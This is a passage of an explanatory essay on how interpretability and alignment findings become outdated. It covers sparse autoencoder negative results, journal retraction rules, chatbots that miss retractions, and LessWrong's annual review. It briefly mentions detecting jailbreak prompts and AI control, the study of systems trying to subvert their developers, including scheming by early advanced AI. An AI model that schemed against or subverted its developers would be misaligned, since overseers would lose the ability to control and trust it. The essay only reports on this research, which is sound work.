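CCS looks for one particular feature. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to find thousands at once, also without labels. It is a small network that takes an activation vector *x*, turns it into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and uses *f* to reconstruct *x*. In a basic version,

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*,

where *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of *f* to zero, so that only a few are active for any given piece of text.

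Researchers hoped that each entry, or *latent*, would correspond to a concept people can recognize. They look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a label such as "cake". They can also turn the latent up and see whether the model starts writing about cake. If this worked well enough, they could see which concepts a model was using, including ones nobody had thought to look for.

By 2024, SAEs had a few practical successes. Researchers had used them to remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a preference model, and stop a model from writing a certain type of code when they had few labelled examples. Each study examined a single case in detail, and the studies varied in how carefully they compared SAEs with simpler methods.

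### The negative results of 2025

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a forum post with its conclusion in the title, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) had tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Rohin Shah, a co-author, had also worked on the CCS paper with Farquhar and had helped to spot the problem with Turner's theorem.

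The test required a detector to generalize to prompts unlike the ones it had trained on. A linear probe on the raw activations can use any pattern in the training examples, including accidental ones. The team thought that a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would have fewer accidental patterns to use, and so would do better on unfamiliar prompts. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of anonymous notes on the post, these prompts were new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training).

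The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect according to the notes. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes are "really good and cheap". Because of this and similar work, they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

The test covers one task, and linear probes were so close to perfect on it that no other method could have done much better. On its own, the test shows that SAEs were unnecessary for this task and did worse than the probes.

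*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper by another team, reaches a similar conclusion from broader tests. It compares SAE probes with simpler ones on many datasets under difficult conditions. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but combining them with the simpler probes did not consistently beat a combination of simpler probes alone. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, two uses for which SAEs had at first looked promising.

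The same team had published more hopeful results on a forum a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* opens by citing that post and saying that their results were "now substantially more negative". They describe being fooled repeatedly by promising results for SAEs, whose advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a good alternative. They add that they had really wanted SAEs to win, which makes the admission more credible.

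Like the PCA result for CCS, these comparisons don't change the measured performance of SAEs, but they make it less impressive. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic problem with a test on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. So an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well with features that are mostly not the real ones. Artificial data may be unlike a language model's activations, but researchers can't run the same check on a real model because they don't know its true features.

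### How much the negative results count against SAEs

In an exchange about the DeepMind post, one researcher argued that some problems, such as poor reconstructions and latents without a clear meaning, are specific to SAEs and are reasons to look for a better tool. But when a simple method matches an SAE, the researcher argued, that counts against interpretability research in general. It means that the task was easier than people had thought, and that studying a model's internals beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people had thought.

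One of the researcher's examples was a 2024 success in which SAEs helped remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies also worked well. As with CCS, the original result still stands, but it is weaker evidence for SAEs.

The argument about interpretability in general goes a little too far, since the DeepMind result is a failure for SAEs but a success for linear probes, which also read the model's internal activations. The comparison also favours linear probes because it starts with a known concept and labelled examples of it, whereas SAEs were supposed to be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* leaves open whether SAEs help with other tasks.

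The Alignment Forum's page for DeepMind's series, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, lists the team's earlier progress report alongside its negative results. Grouping posts this way takes little effort and connects an old post with a later one. It helps only readers who open the series page, but they can tell from the later post's title alone that the team changed its mind.

### Where the two methods stand in 2026

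CCS has held up best in the parts it shares with simpler methods. Farquhar and colleagues thought contrast pairs might still be useful, and their probes trained with labels worked well in every experiment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports that simple probes can recover what a model knows in a controlled setting. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by changing the normalization to deal with distracting features such as Alice's opinion, but acknowledges that the most prominent feature left afterward may not be knowledge. The original problem of checking a model's beliefs when people can't label the answers is still open, and probes trained with labels don't solve it.

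SAEs are still an active research topic. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calls them a promising tool but also mentions the growing number of negative results. As of 2026, the claim that SAEs improve detectors for known concepts has been undercut, and the claim that they can uncover unknown concepts is disputed.

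## Errata and retraction in journals and on forums

Nobody has added a warning to the CCS paper, and the usual rules of scientific journals would not require one, because they cover error and misconduct and the paper's accuracy figures were honest and correct. Journals have much more elaborate procedures than forums for marking a paper that is wrong, but these procedures leave out many of the ways a text can become misleading. Researchers also keep citing papers long after their retraction.

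### How a journal corrects a paper

Many journals follow guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises editors and publishers. Under COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), an author, an institution, a reader or the editor can ask for a retraction. The editor decides, and can retract a paper even if all its authors object.

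Editors have four main options. The table combines COPE's rules with the criteria in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, which covers COPE's 2025 revision.

| Action | When an editor takes it | What happens to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correction (also called an erratum or corrigendum) | A small error leaves the conclusions standing | It stays up, with a notice of the change |
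| Expression of concern | Doubts are serious and credible, but the evidence is inconclusive | It stays up, with a warning |
| Retraction | The findings are clearly unreliable, or there was misconduct such as plagiarism | It stays up, labelled as retracted |
| Removal | The text is defamatory, say, or a serious risk to health | Only the title, authors and similar details stay up |

Under ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a journal that corrects a paper should publish a notice, post a new version that lists the changes and their dates, archive the earlier versions, and mark those as out of date. If an honest mistake changes the conclusions but the underlying science seems sound, the journal can retract the paper and publish a corrected one in its place.

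ICMJE limits corrections to "errors of fact that should have been recognized at the time of publication". It does not count matters of debate or advances in science and methods as errors, and recommends letters, online discussion or new papers for those. By this standard, janus's claim about how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 needed a correction, but Turner's theorems, the accuracy figures for CCS and Yudkowsky's essay on wishes did not. Redwood's complaint about its own tone would be a borderline case. ICMJE also allows editors to leave errors in old papers uncorrected, because the authors or data may be hard to find and a correction may no longer matter much. It suggests ten years as a rough cut-off.

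COPE advises against retracting part of a paper, since readers then struggle to tell which parts they can rely on. Readers of Redwood's second note have the same problem.

Forums have no real equivalent of an expression of concern, the notice a journal uses to warn readers about a paper while a concern is unresolved. COPE issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an editor should publish one if resolving a credible concern will take some time, such as several months. The editor may later clear the paper, correct it, retract it, or report that the matter could not be resolved. A critic on a forum can post a comment within minutes, but it has no more official standing than any other comment.

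Journals are also slow to retract papers. COPE tells editors to retract a paper as soon as possible once they are convinced it is seriously flawed, without waiting for uncooperative authors. Andrew Grey, an Auckland academic whose investigations have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that this was too vague. He wanted journals to publish the notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, a step that can currently take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the time needed to reach a decision varies too much for a fixed deadline. Authors sometimes threaten to sue, which makes editors more cautious. By contrast, janus corrected the mode collapse post eleven days after publishing it.

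### Getting the notice to the reader

A retraction does little good if readers can't see it. Publishers used to display retractions in different ways, and some deleted the paper's database record instead of updating it. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO) tried to fix this with a voluntary standard, NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). It leaves the decision to retract to editors and covers what happens next:

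- The publisher puts "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. The colon prevents confusion with papers whose titles contain the word for other reasons, such as "Retracted Teeth".
- The PDF gets a watermark, and a header on its pages gives the date of retraction.
- The paper and the notice link to each other, ideally at the top of the page, and anyone can read the notice for free.
- The word "RETRACTED:" also appears in any citation that a reader downloads from the page.
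- The publisher informs the databases and archives that received the paper, and considers informing preprint servers, which may have an earlier copy.

Much of the standard concerns *metadata*, the structured information about a paper that computers exchange. NISO defined 23 items for the retracted paper and 20 for the notice, eight of them essential in each case. A database can use these to update its record without anyone reading the notice. NISO acknowledged that publishers don't always know where copies are. It also left out ordinary corrections, so its detailed rules for titles and watermarks don't apply to a paper with one wrong number.

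PubMed, the biomedical database of the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), covers corrections too. According to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, the record of a corrected article has a line beginning "Erratum in" that links to the notice, and the notice links back. NLM has linked articles to published comments in the same way since 1989. A comment qualifies only if it was written mainly to discuss the article, so a passing mention doesn't count. Under a rule like this, Roger's critique of CCS would have qualified, but many of the nearly thirty links under Burns's forum post probably would not.

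### Preprints

Many machine learning papers appear first, or only, on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review. Authors can replace a paper at any time, and the server keeps every version with its date. For example, the listing for Thelwall (2026), *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, has one identifier for the paper as a whole and another for the version of 18 April 2026. A citation can therefore specify the exact version that the citing writer read.

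Authors can also withdraw a paper from arXiv. This adds a new version that gives the reason for the withdrawal in place of the text, but the earlier versions remain available. The effect is similar to a retraction, except that it normally depends on the author's initiative, since there is no journal editor to step in if the author does nothing.

Version numbers help when an author has changed a claim, but not when the text is unchanged and the relevant newer findings are in other people's papers, as with the paper on CCS. Copies can also become outdated, as the conference's abstract of Redwood's paper did.

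### Do readers notice?

Most authors who cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction. In an analysis of 13,252 passages in the biomedical literature that cited a paper after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025), a presentation by a co-chair of the group that wrote the standard, puts the usual figure in such studies at about 5%. In the biomedical analysis, authors cited papers in much the same way before and after retraction. They did stop citing retracted papers as the papers aged, but researchers eventually stop citing most papers.

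Some of these authors may have saved the PDF before the retraction, or copied the reference from someone else's bibliography. NISO blames unclear and inconsistent labels for part of the problem, but its standard is too recent to have affected most of the citations in these studies. Better labels could help with new downloads but can't change PDFs that people have already saved.

Expressions of concern may not do much better. Avery Orrall reported on an analysis that found other researchers kept citing one author's clinical trials after journals had flagged them. The team behind the analysis believed the result applied more widely, because the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, who studies how retracted science spreads, was less convinced that one author's work could support such a general conclusion.

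Failed replications are a closer parallel to CCS, since journals don't normally retract a paper only because another team gets a different result. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, by about 16 citations a year according to Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations*. The difference didn't shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the nonreplicable papers mentioned the failed replication.

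This doesn't show that researchers prefer false results, because surprising findings may both attract more citations and be more likely to fail to replicate. But only 12% of the citations mentioned the replications, even though these were published studies in fields where people were paying close attention to the problem. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a critique on another page will reach the original's readers.

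People who have read a correction may still use the original claim. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. When asked about the fire afterwards, many people still used the paint and gas to explain it, including people who remembered the correction. This was much less common when the correction also supplied another cause, such as arson.

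This *continued influence effect* suggests a weakness in janus's note, which ruled out RLHF without naming the real method, FeedME. We can't tell from the experiment how much this mattered, because a short story about a fire is very different from a technical post that a specialist reads closely. Still, janus could easily have added that one word.

### Chatbots and retracted papers

Many people now ask a chatbot about research instead of looking up the paper. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate the quality of 217 studies, 30 times each. All the studies had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them or they had other known problems. None of the 6,510 evaluations mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the studies received fairly high ratings. The team also asked the chatbot about claims from these papers that researchers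 had long since disproved. It judged them true in well over half of cases, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons.

In one study, 21 chatbots often made mistakes when asked directly which papers had been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave each chatbot a list of 132 publications, which included the 50 most cited retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt. The same prompt produced different answers on different attempts.

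Another test gave a milder result. A team asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The model's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report reposted by beSpacific.

One likely reason for these failures is the models' training text. If only about one citation in twenty mentions the retraction, the training text will contain many passages that treat the paper as sound for each one that doesn't. Elizabeth-Marie Helms, a librarian at Indiana University, asked what a retraction is to a language model "but another token". That is a little too pessimistic, since a model can learn that a paper was retracted if enough of its training text mentions the retraction, though for most retracted papers too little of it does.

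ChatGPT 4o-mini and GPT-4o are now old models, and the results of testing them may not apply to current ones. A chatbot that searches the web can also open the journal's page and find "RETRACTED:" in the title, if the publisher has added it. None of these studies tested forum posts. A chatbot that opened Turner's post on power-seeking would find his note in the first lines. Burns's post on CCS has no such note, so the chatbot would have to follow the right link or search for critiques of the method.

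### Scientists who doubt their own results

A journal can retract a paper only if its editors learn of a problem, and the author is often the first to suspect one. The psychologist Julia Rohrer and her colleagues therefore set up the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own findings. The first round ran from December 2017 to July 2018 and drew only six statements, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The final paper, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney, et al., 2021), contains 13 statements.

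The team ran an anonymous survey across several fields to find out why so few people had come forward. Rohrer wrote on Social Science Space that almost half of the respondents had lost confidence in a finding they had published. The sample was not representative, and people with doubts may have been more likely to answer, so the true proportion could be much lower. But *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* reports in its abstract that such doubts rarely become public, which is consistent with the small number of statements.

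Some respondents kept quiet because they feared for their reputation or career, and others because they worried about the effect on coauthors or doctoral students. Some thought that nobody would care. Others did not know how to publish a change of mind, because there was no procedure and no obvious place for it. Doubts that fall short of a proven error are awkward to admit in a journal. The author may have nothing specific to correct, and a retraction would give the paper the same PubMed label as one retracted for fraud.

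Forum authors face fewer practical obstacles, since they can add a paragraph to their own post without asking an editor and word it as they like. Turner's judgement that his post was correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" would not fit any of the four standard journal actions. In a post for the London School of Economics, Rohrer (2021) suggested that the fixed journal article may conflict with self-correction, and that science may need formats with version control. LessWrong already has version control, though few readers look at it.

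### What the forums provide

Authors on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can edit their posts and retract their comments. Retracting a comment crosses out the text but leaves it and the replies readable. Journals treat retracted papers in a similar way.

Posts don't have a retraction button like this. An author who no longer wants a post to be read as current can add a note, change the title, or move the post back to drafts. Moving it to drafts takes it off the public site and breaks links to it, which is closer to removal. COPE reserves removal for extreme cases because other people may already have read and cited the text.

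Some of LessWrong's topic tags, such as "Updated Beliefs (examples of)" and "Postmortems & Retrospectives", are meant for posts in which someone describes having changed their mind. *Takeaways*, for example, fits the second well. The overly positive post that came before it needs a warning, which neither tag would provide.

Many authors also begin a post with an "epistemic status", a line about how confident they are or how much work they put in. This helps readers weigh a new post, but it describes the author's confidence on the day of writing. If the author has since given up the view, an old post that opens with "fairly confident" may mislead readers more than one with no such line.

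Neither forum appears to require authors to mark known errors. The notes by janus, Redwood, Turner and Yudkowsky were all voluntary. Moderators can decide whether to promote a post, but nobody serves as an editor who investigates complaints and can attach a notice against the author's wishes. On the wiki, by contrast, other users can edit pages, which made it possible both to add the unsourced sentence about CEV and to delete it.

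### Mistakes pages and forecasts with updates

Some bloggers keep a public list of their errors. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has a page called "Mistakes" for significant errors, partly to help readers judge how far to trust him. He leaves out small errors and failed predictions. The programmer Dan Luu has a similar page for the major errors on his blog, but omits typos because he makes so many that including them would make the list useless.

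A page like this helps readers decide whether to trust Alexander on a new subject, because it shows what kinds of mistake he has made and how he responded. It is less useful to someone who reaches a faulty post from a search engine and has no reason to look for a separate list. Each faulty post therefore needs its own note, which the list can link to.

Forecasts are easier to keep up to date than arguments because they come with dates for checking them. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass humans. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a dated note near the beginning explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI at the time of publication and that its median estimates were somewhat later. It has also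 published revised timelines. In early 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted.

The November note records what the forecasters believed at the time and corrects a specific misunderstanding, which is more than most notes on old posts do. As with Turner's audit, though, the grading was a self-assessment, and the forecasters had to decide how to score non-numerical predictions. The format also depends on an organisation whose job is to keep forecasting. A researcher who wrote one post in 2019 and then changed careers has no similar reason to come back every year.

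### Should authors have to mark their errors?

The argument for a formal rule is that a newcomer can't tell from an old post that its author gave up the main claim years ago in a comment somewhere else. The author, who knows this, could save every later reader the trouble of finding out.

The Alignment Forum's founders wanted an archive as well as a place for drafts, and old posts are still on reading lists. A casual remark that a course assigns to beginners is no longer just a draft, whatever its author intended. This weakens the objection that forum posts are drafts, which nobody expects people to maintain. The objection works better against a broad rule than a narrow one. ICMJE doesn't require corrections for ideas that the field has moved beyond, even in formal papers, so it would be odd to hold blog posts to a stricter standard.

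Upkeep also takes time. A researcher with 200 posts who spent 20 minutes a year checking each one would need about 67 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work, and most of the posts would need no change. Requiring researchers to reread everything would be unreasonable, but adding a link to an old post after publicly rejecting its main claim would take only a few minutes. Turner could have done this when he published his essay on reward.

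The most serious worry is that penalties would make authors less candid. COPE states that retraction is mainly meant to correct the literature rather than to punish authors, but the scientists in Rohrer's survey still worried about their reputations. If authors lost karma or standing for writing a status note, some would avoid writing one, or would describe a refuted claim as merely disputed. This is a good reason not to attach penalties to notes, but a weaker reason not to expect authors to write them. Expecting notes might even make admitting a mistake feel more ordinary. Rohrer's team had similar hopes for psychology, and suggested lowering the threshold for corrections and perhaps finding another word for retraction.

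A rule would also need someone to enforce it. That would be simple in janus's case, because OpenAI either used RLHF on the model or did not. For "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a moderator would have to decide what Yudkowsky meant in 2007 and whether GPT-4 had refuted it, questions on which people who know the essay well disagree. Journal editors have COPE's flowcharts and can ask the author's university to investigate, yet they often take months over questions that are mostly about data. Moderators could avoid most of these judgements by borrowing from the expression of concern and linking to a substantial critique at the top of a post, without deciding who is right. The author could then reply there.

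## The LessWrong annual review

LessWrong's editors cannot attach a warning to a post against its author's wishes, but once a year the site's users review old posts and vote on them. LessWrong describes this annual review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Journal referees read a paper before publication, while LessWrong's users review posts about a year or more after publication, when flaws have had time to surface. The team designed the review mainly to find the best posts, and it is much worse at finding outdated ones.

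### What the review is for

The first review opened in November 2019 and covered posts from 2018. The team wanted to know which posts were still valuable once the initial excitement had faded. It also wanted to give authors "an incentive to clean up ideas" that had proved important but were badly presented. The best posts would form a lasting collection, and the team printed those from 2018, 2019 and 2020 as books.

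The team chose a delay of about a year, reasoning that readers would no longer be caught up in the news of the day but could still remember how a post had affected them.

The LessWrong team argues every year about whether the review is worth the effort. The team member who opened the review of 2024 posts admitted to being sceptical but still recommended taking part. Much of the writing on LessWrong is about questions that no quick experiment can settle, so somebody has to check whether the ideas that excited people still make sense. The same team member thought that spreading corrections to ideas that were already widespread could be "pretty hopeless".

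### From nomination to the top 50

The review of posts from 2024 opened on 1 December 2025, and the team published the results on 7 February 2026. It had four steps:

1. For about two weeks, users cast preliminary votes. One positive vote nominates a post, and a second sends it on to the next step.
2. For about a month, users write reviews, which appear as special comments under the post. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote.
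3. For two weeks, users cast final votes. The voting page makes them at least skim a post's reviews before they settle on a score.
4. The team publishes a ranking and displays the top 50 on a page called "The Best of LessWrong". It treats the vote as a strong guide but may make exceptions.

A vote of 1 means that a post was good, 4 that it was important and 9 that it was extremely important. Votes can also be negative. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength *s* uses *s*(*s* + 1)/2 of them, so a 1 uses 1 point, a 4 uses 10 and a 9 uses 45.

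Suppose a voter gives a 9 to eight posts, a 4 to sixteen and a 1 to thirty. These votes use 8 × 45 + 16 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 550 points, which is 50 over the limit of 500, so the site scales all the votes down in proportion. If it multiplies each by 500/550, a 9 counts as about 8.2 and a 4 as about 3.6.

The site then weights each vote by the voter's standing. In earlier years, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other people's. Raemon, a member of the team, explained in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) that this sharp cutoff was arbitrary. The site now multiplies each vote by the user's "Strong Vote power", the karma their strongest ordinary vote adds to a post. Users reach about 6 fairly quickly, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have 14. The 8.2 from the example would add about 49 to a post's total if the voter's power were 6, and about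 115 if it were 14.

One commenter complained that a budget of 500 points favours very active users. Somebody who has read 40 of the posts and gives each a 1 spends only 40 points, and few people will bother to raise their votes to use up the rest.

Another commenter worked out how to exploit the voting rule. Small votes use the least of a voter's budget, so a voter who only cares about one subject can give +1 to 250 posts about it and −1 to 250 posts about other things. This moves every post in the first group two points ahead of every post in the second. The commenter worried that posts about AI would swamp everything else. If many people vote like this, a post's low rank may reflect its subject more than its argument.

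### How many posts get a verdict

The percentages in this table are shares of all the posts written that year.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 (10.6%) | 671 (13.9%) |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 (3.3%) | 196 (4.1%) |
| Displayed | 50 (0.8%) | 50 (1.0%) |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |

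The shares rose mostly because people wrote 23% fewer posts in 2024. The number of posts that got through the review hardly changed, presumably because it depends on how many people are willing to write reviews. About 100 people write them each year, covering roughly 200 posts. The review did not rank the other 96% of posts from 2024.

Turnout has grown a lot since the first review, in which 59 people voted, but regular users still cast most of the votes. In the vote on posts from 2022, 121 of the 333 voters had at least 1,000 karma, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (Ben Pace, 2024). They cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes, and under the old rule each of those votes counted three times. These users have probably been on the site long enough to know which arguments have failed, but they may also have been the most enthusiastic about those arguments.

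### Does anyone look for errors?

A commenter on the 2024 review objected that users can't learn from the process whether the site is full of false ideas, because it includes no attempt to prove any of them false. The commenter compared it to a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and you have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards to turn over are the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people turn over the A and the 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

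On this view, the review collects posts that people still like and evaluates how good they are. The commenter suggested an "anti-review" of posts that were once popular and now look false or hopelessly confused, but conceded that its social side would be even worse.

One commenter replied that the review already provides such a list, which consists of the most upvoted posts minus those that did well in the review. The commenter argued that a post needs only a few people who still see something in it to go forward, so nobody will bother with an obvious fad, and that this is fine if everyone knows it was a fad. The commenter added that people occasionally nominate a post because they think it is bad and want others to look back at it.

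This is easy to try on posts from 2022. In a LessWrong list sorted by karma, *Toni Kurz and the Insanity of Climbing Mountains* has 271 points and *Humans are very reliable agents* has 269. The first has two reviews and came 36th in the final vote. The second has no reviews, so it isn't in the ranking, and the same is true of *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, which has 277 points. The subtraction would count both unreviewed posts as discredited, but it shows only that nobody reviewed them. They may be wrong, or their readers may not have had time to write reviews.

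The reply also relies on everyone knowing which posts were fads. Regular users might know, but newcomers don't, and they are the people an outdated post is most likely to mislead.

The rules also discourage critics. If a post has no reviews, the first person to write one helps it into the final vote, even if the review is scathing. One commenter noted that a critic could "lie in ambush" until an admirer had written a review, but that this takes a lot of tedious coordination. They proposed letting people flag a review as critical, so that it wouldn't help the post qualify. Someone replied that any new review also brings the post back to the front page, where its fans may see it and vote for it.

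### How superseded posts have ranked

Several of the posts from the earlier cases went through the reviews of 2022 and 2023. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks 161 posts and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks 214. (Both lists start at 0, so the ranks below are one higher than the numbers printed there.)

| Post | Year | Rank | What people knew when they voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's essay on reward | 2022 | 5th | Turner had added a note limiting its scope |
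| Burns's post on CCS | 2022 | 50th | Roger and the DeepMind team had published their critiques |
| janus's post on mode collapse | 2022 | 97th | The correction was at the top |
| Redwood's *Takeaways* | 2022 | 142nd | The post was itself an admission |
| Redwood's first post on the injury classifier | 2022 | Not ranked | The status note was at the top |
| Barnett's post on value specification | 2023 | 63rd | MIRI's staff disputed it |
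| Emmons's critique of CCS | 2023 | 64th | The post was itself a critique |

By the final vote in January 2024, a long review in the comments on Burns's post had linked to the main critiques. The post still came 50th, the last place in the top 50.

Voters rate how important a contribution was, and a post can be important even if the main hope it describes fails, so a high rating wasn't necessarily careless. But a visitor who finds Burns's post among the best of 2022 will probably take this as a sign that the method works.

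A short review of *Mysteries of mode collapse* appears at the end of the post's copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The reviewer thought the post's biggest contribution was to popularize a name for the phenomenon, and otherwise considered it a case study whose exact details weren't so important. In a later edit, the reviewer added that it had introduced more useful concepts than they remembered. This is a reasonable assessment of the post's influence, but the exact details included the training method, which people kept getting wrong. The review doesn't mention the correction or Conjecture's follow-up, which had been out for months.

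Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* ranked fifth in both the preliminary and final votes. By the final vote, Turner had added a note, dated 18 September 2023, explaining that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which has a similar message, came 39th. So voters strongly endorsed the idea before Turner's 2025 audit and the 2026 reward-seeking experiment.

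Posts that test or correct earlier claims tend to do worse than the posts that made the claims. Emmons's critique came 64th, but Roger's experiments, the DeepMind team's post and Conjecture's follow-up on mode collapse are missing from the ranking for 2023. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, which corrects a claim in one of Yudkowsky's books, came 113th, and Cederborg's post about the flaw in a version of CEV came 205th. A likely reason is that a correction mostly matters to people who have read the original, while voters give a 9 to posts that changed how somebody thinks.

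It is hard to tell how much the written reviews affect the result. *Simulators*, another post by janus, fell from 3rd in the preliminary votes listed in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) to 15th in the final ranking. *The shard theory of human values* fell from 15th to 49th, and *Let's think about slowing down AI* rose from 9th to 4th. The reviews may have changed people's minds, but the two rounds also had different voters.

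### What the written reviews catch

The reviews are a better source of warnings than the ranks. The organizers ask for specific comments, such as that a post seems to cause a particular misunderstanding. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* lists new information, including a rebuttal of a post's key argument, first among the things the team hopes for. The team gave 31 of that year's 227 reviews prizes of $50 to $200.

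Some reviews serve as status notes. One on LessWrong calls a post "a neat progress update, though largely obsoleted by more recent posts". Newcomers need to know this, but the note would be more useful above the post than below it. Another reviewer assessed a defence of responsible scaling policies, which set out when AI companies would pause development for safety reasons. The reviewer found the post mostly reasonable in retrospect, but thought it should have mentioned that voluntary commitments were unlikely to make a company pause on its own for as long as it took to reach a reasonable level of safety.

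Authors can also review their own posts, and the site prompts them to say what they would change and to "consider actually changing it". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* came 26th for 2023. Its author wrote on LessWrong that some of its claims were "now incorrect", and had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and related techniques.

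This self-review is frank, but it also shows how quickly such a verdict can go out of date. The review of 2023 posts ended in February 2025. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders came out the next month and weakened one of the reasons for the author's change of mind, but the site doesn't schedule later checks of its reviews.

Turner's rewrite of his power-seeking post is the clearest example of the review leading an author to change a text. A critical review with at least 10 karma also appears next to the post it criticizes whenever the site features that post as a winner. The team advises critics to put their main argument in the first sentence, because that may be all that people see.

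John Wentworth benefited from this rule. The top post of 2023 was about *AI control*, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their developers. Wentworth argued in his review that scheming by early advanced systems accounts for only a small part of the danger. In his view, the harder problem is getting such systems to work out how to align much more capable ones, because people would struggle to check the answer. Raemon didn't fully agree, but wrote that no other review had changed his picture of the world so directly.

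Readers who skim the page of winners now see Wentworth's objection beside the post. This is close to a journal's expression of concern, since nobody had to decide who was right, but the site does it only for winning posts.

### What readers see on the other posts

The winning posts, which LessWrong says users have voted on for "how well they have stood the test of time", get short descriptions on the "Best of" page. As of November 2026, the description of Max Harms's proposal to train AI systems only for *corrigibility*, which roughly means willingness to be corrected, ended with an unusually candid sentence: "He's unsure this works, and later found serious flaws."

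That is a good, short status note, and it is on a page of recommendations, where readers most need one. But it doesn't identify the flaws, and someone who finds the proposal through a search engine won't see the "Best of" page.

Posts that do badly get much less attention. In the 2022 review, 168 posts reached the final vote, but the results page lists only the 161 with a positive score and omits the seven that voters liked least. Those seven would be natural candidates for a warning. Leaving them out spares their authors some embarrassment, but it also hides the closest thing the review has to a finding that a post is bad.

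The reviews stay under the post, among the other comments. Lists of posts show how many reviews each post has, but not whether they were favourable.

A post that nobody nominated looks the same after the review as it did before, and nobody nominated 86% of the posts from 2024. The review has never covered posts from before 2018, such as Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes.

Articles published elsewhere can take part if somebody submits a link to them. In the 2024 review, a user who submitted a link to an essay called *Thresholding* found that the site had recorded the date of the repost as the publication date, which would have put the essay in the wrong year. A team member fixed the date by hand, and the essay finished in the top 50.

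### A forecast that changed six months after the vote

Posts are about 13 to 25 months old when the review's results come out. If a claim fails after that, the post has already had its only review. Turner rewrote his power-seeking post for a review that ended in February 2021, and he disowned the post in May 2023.

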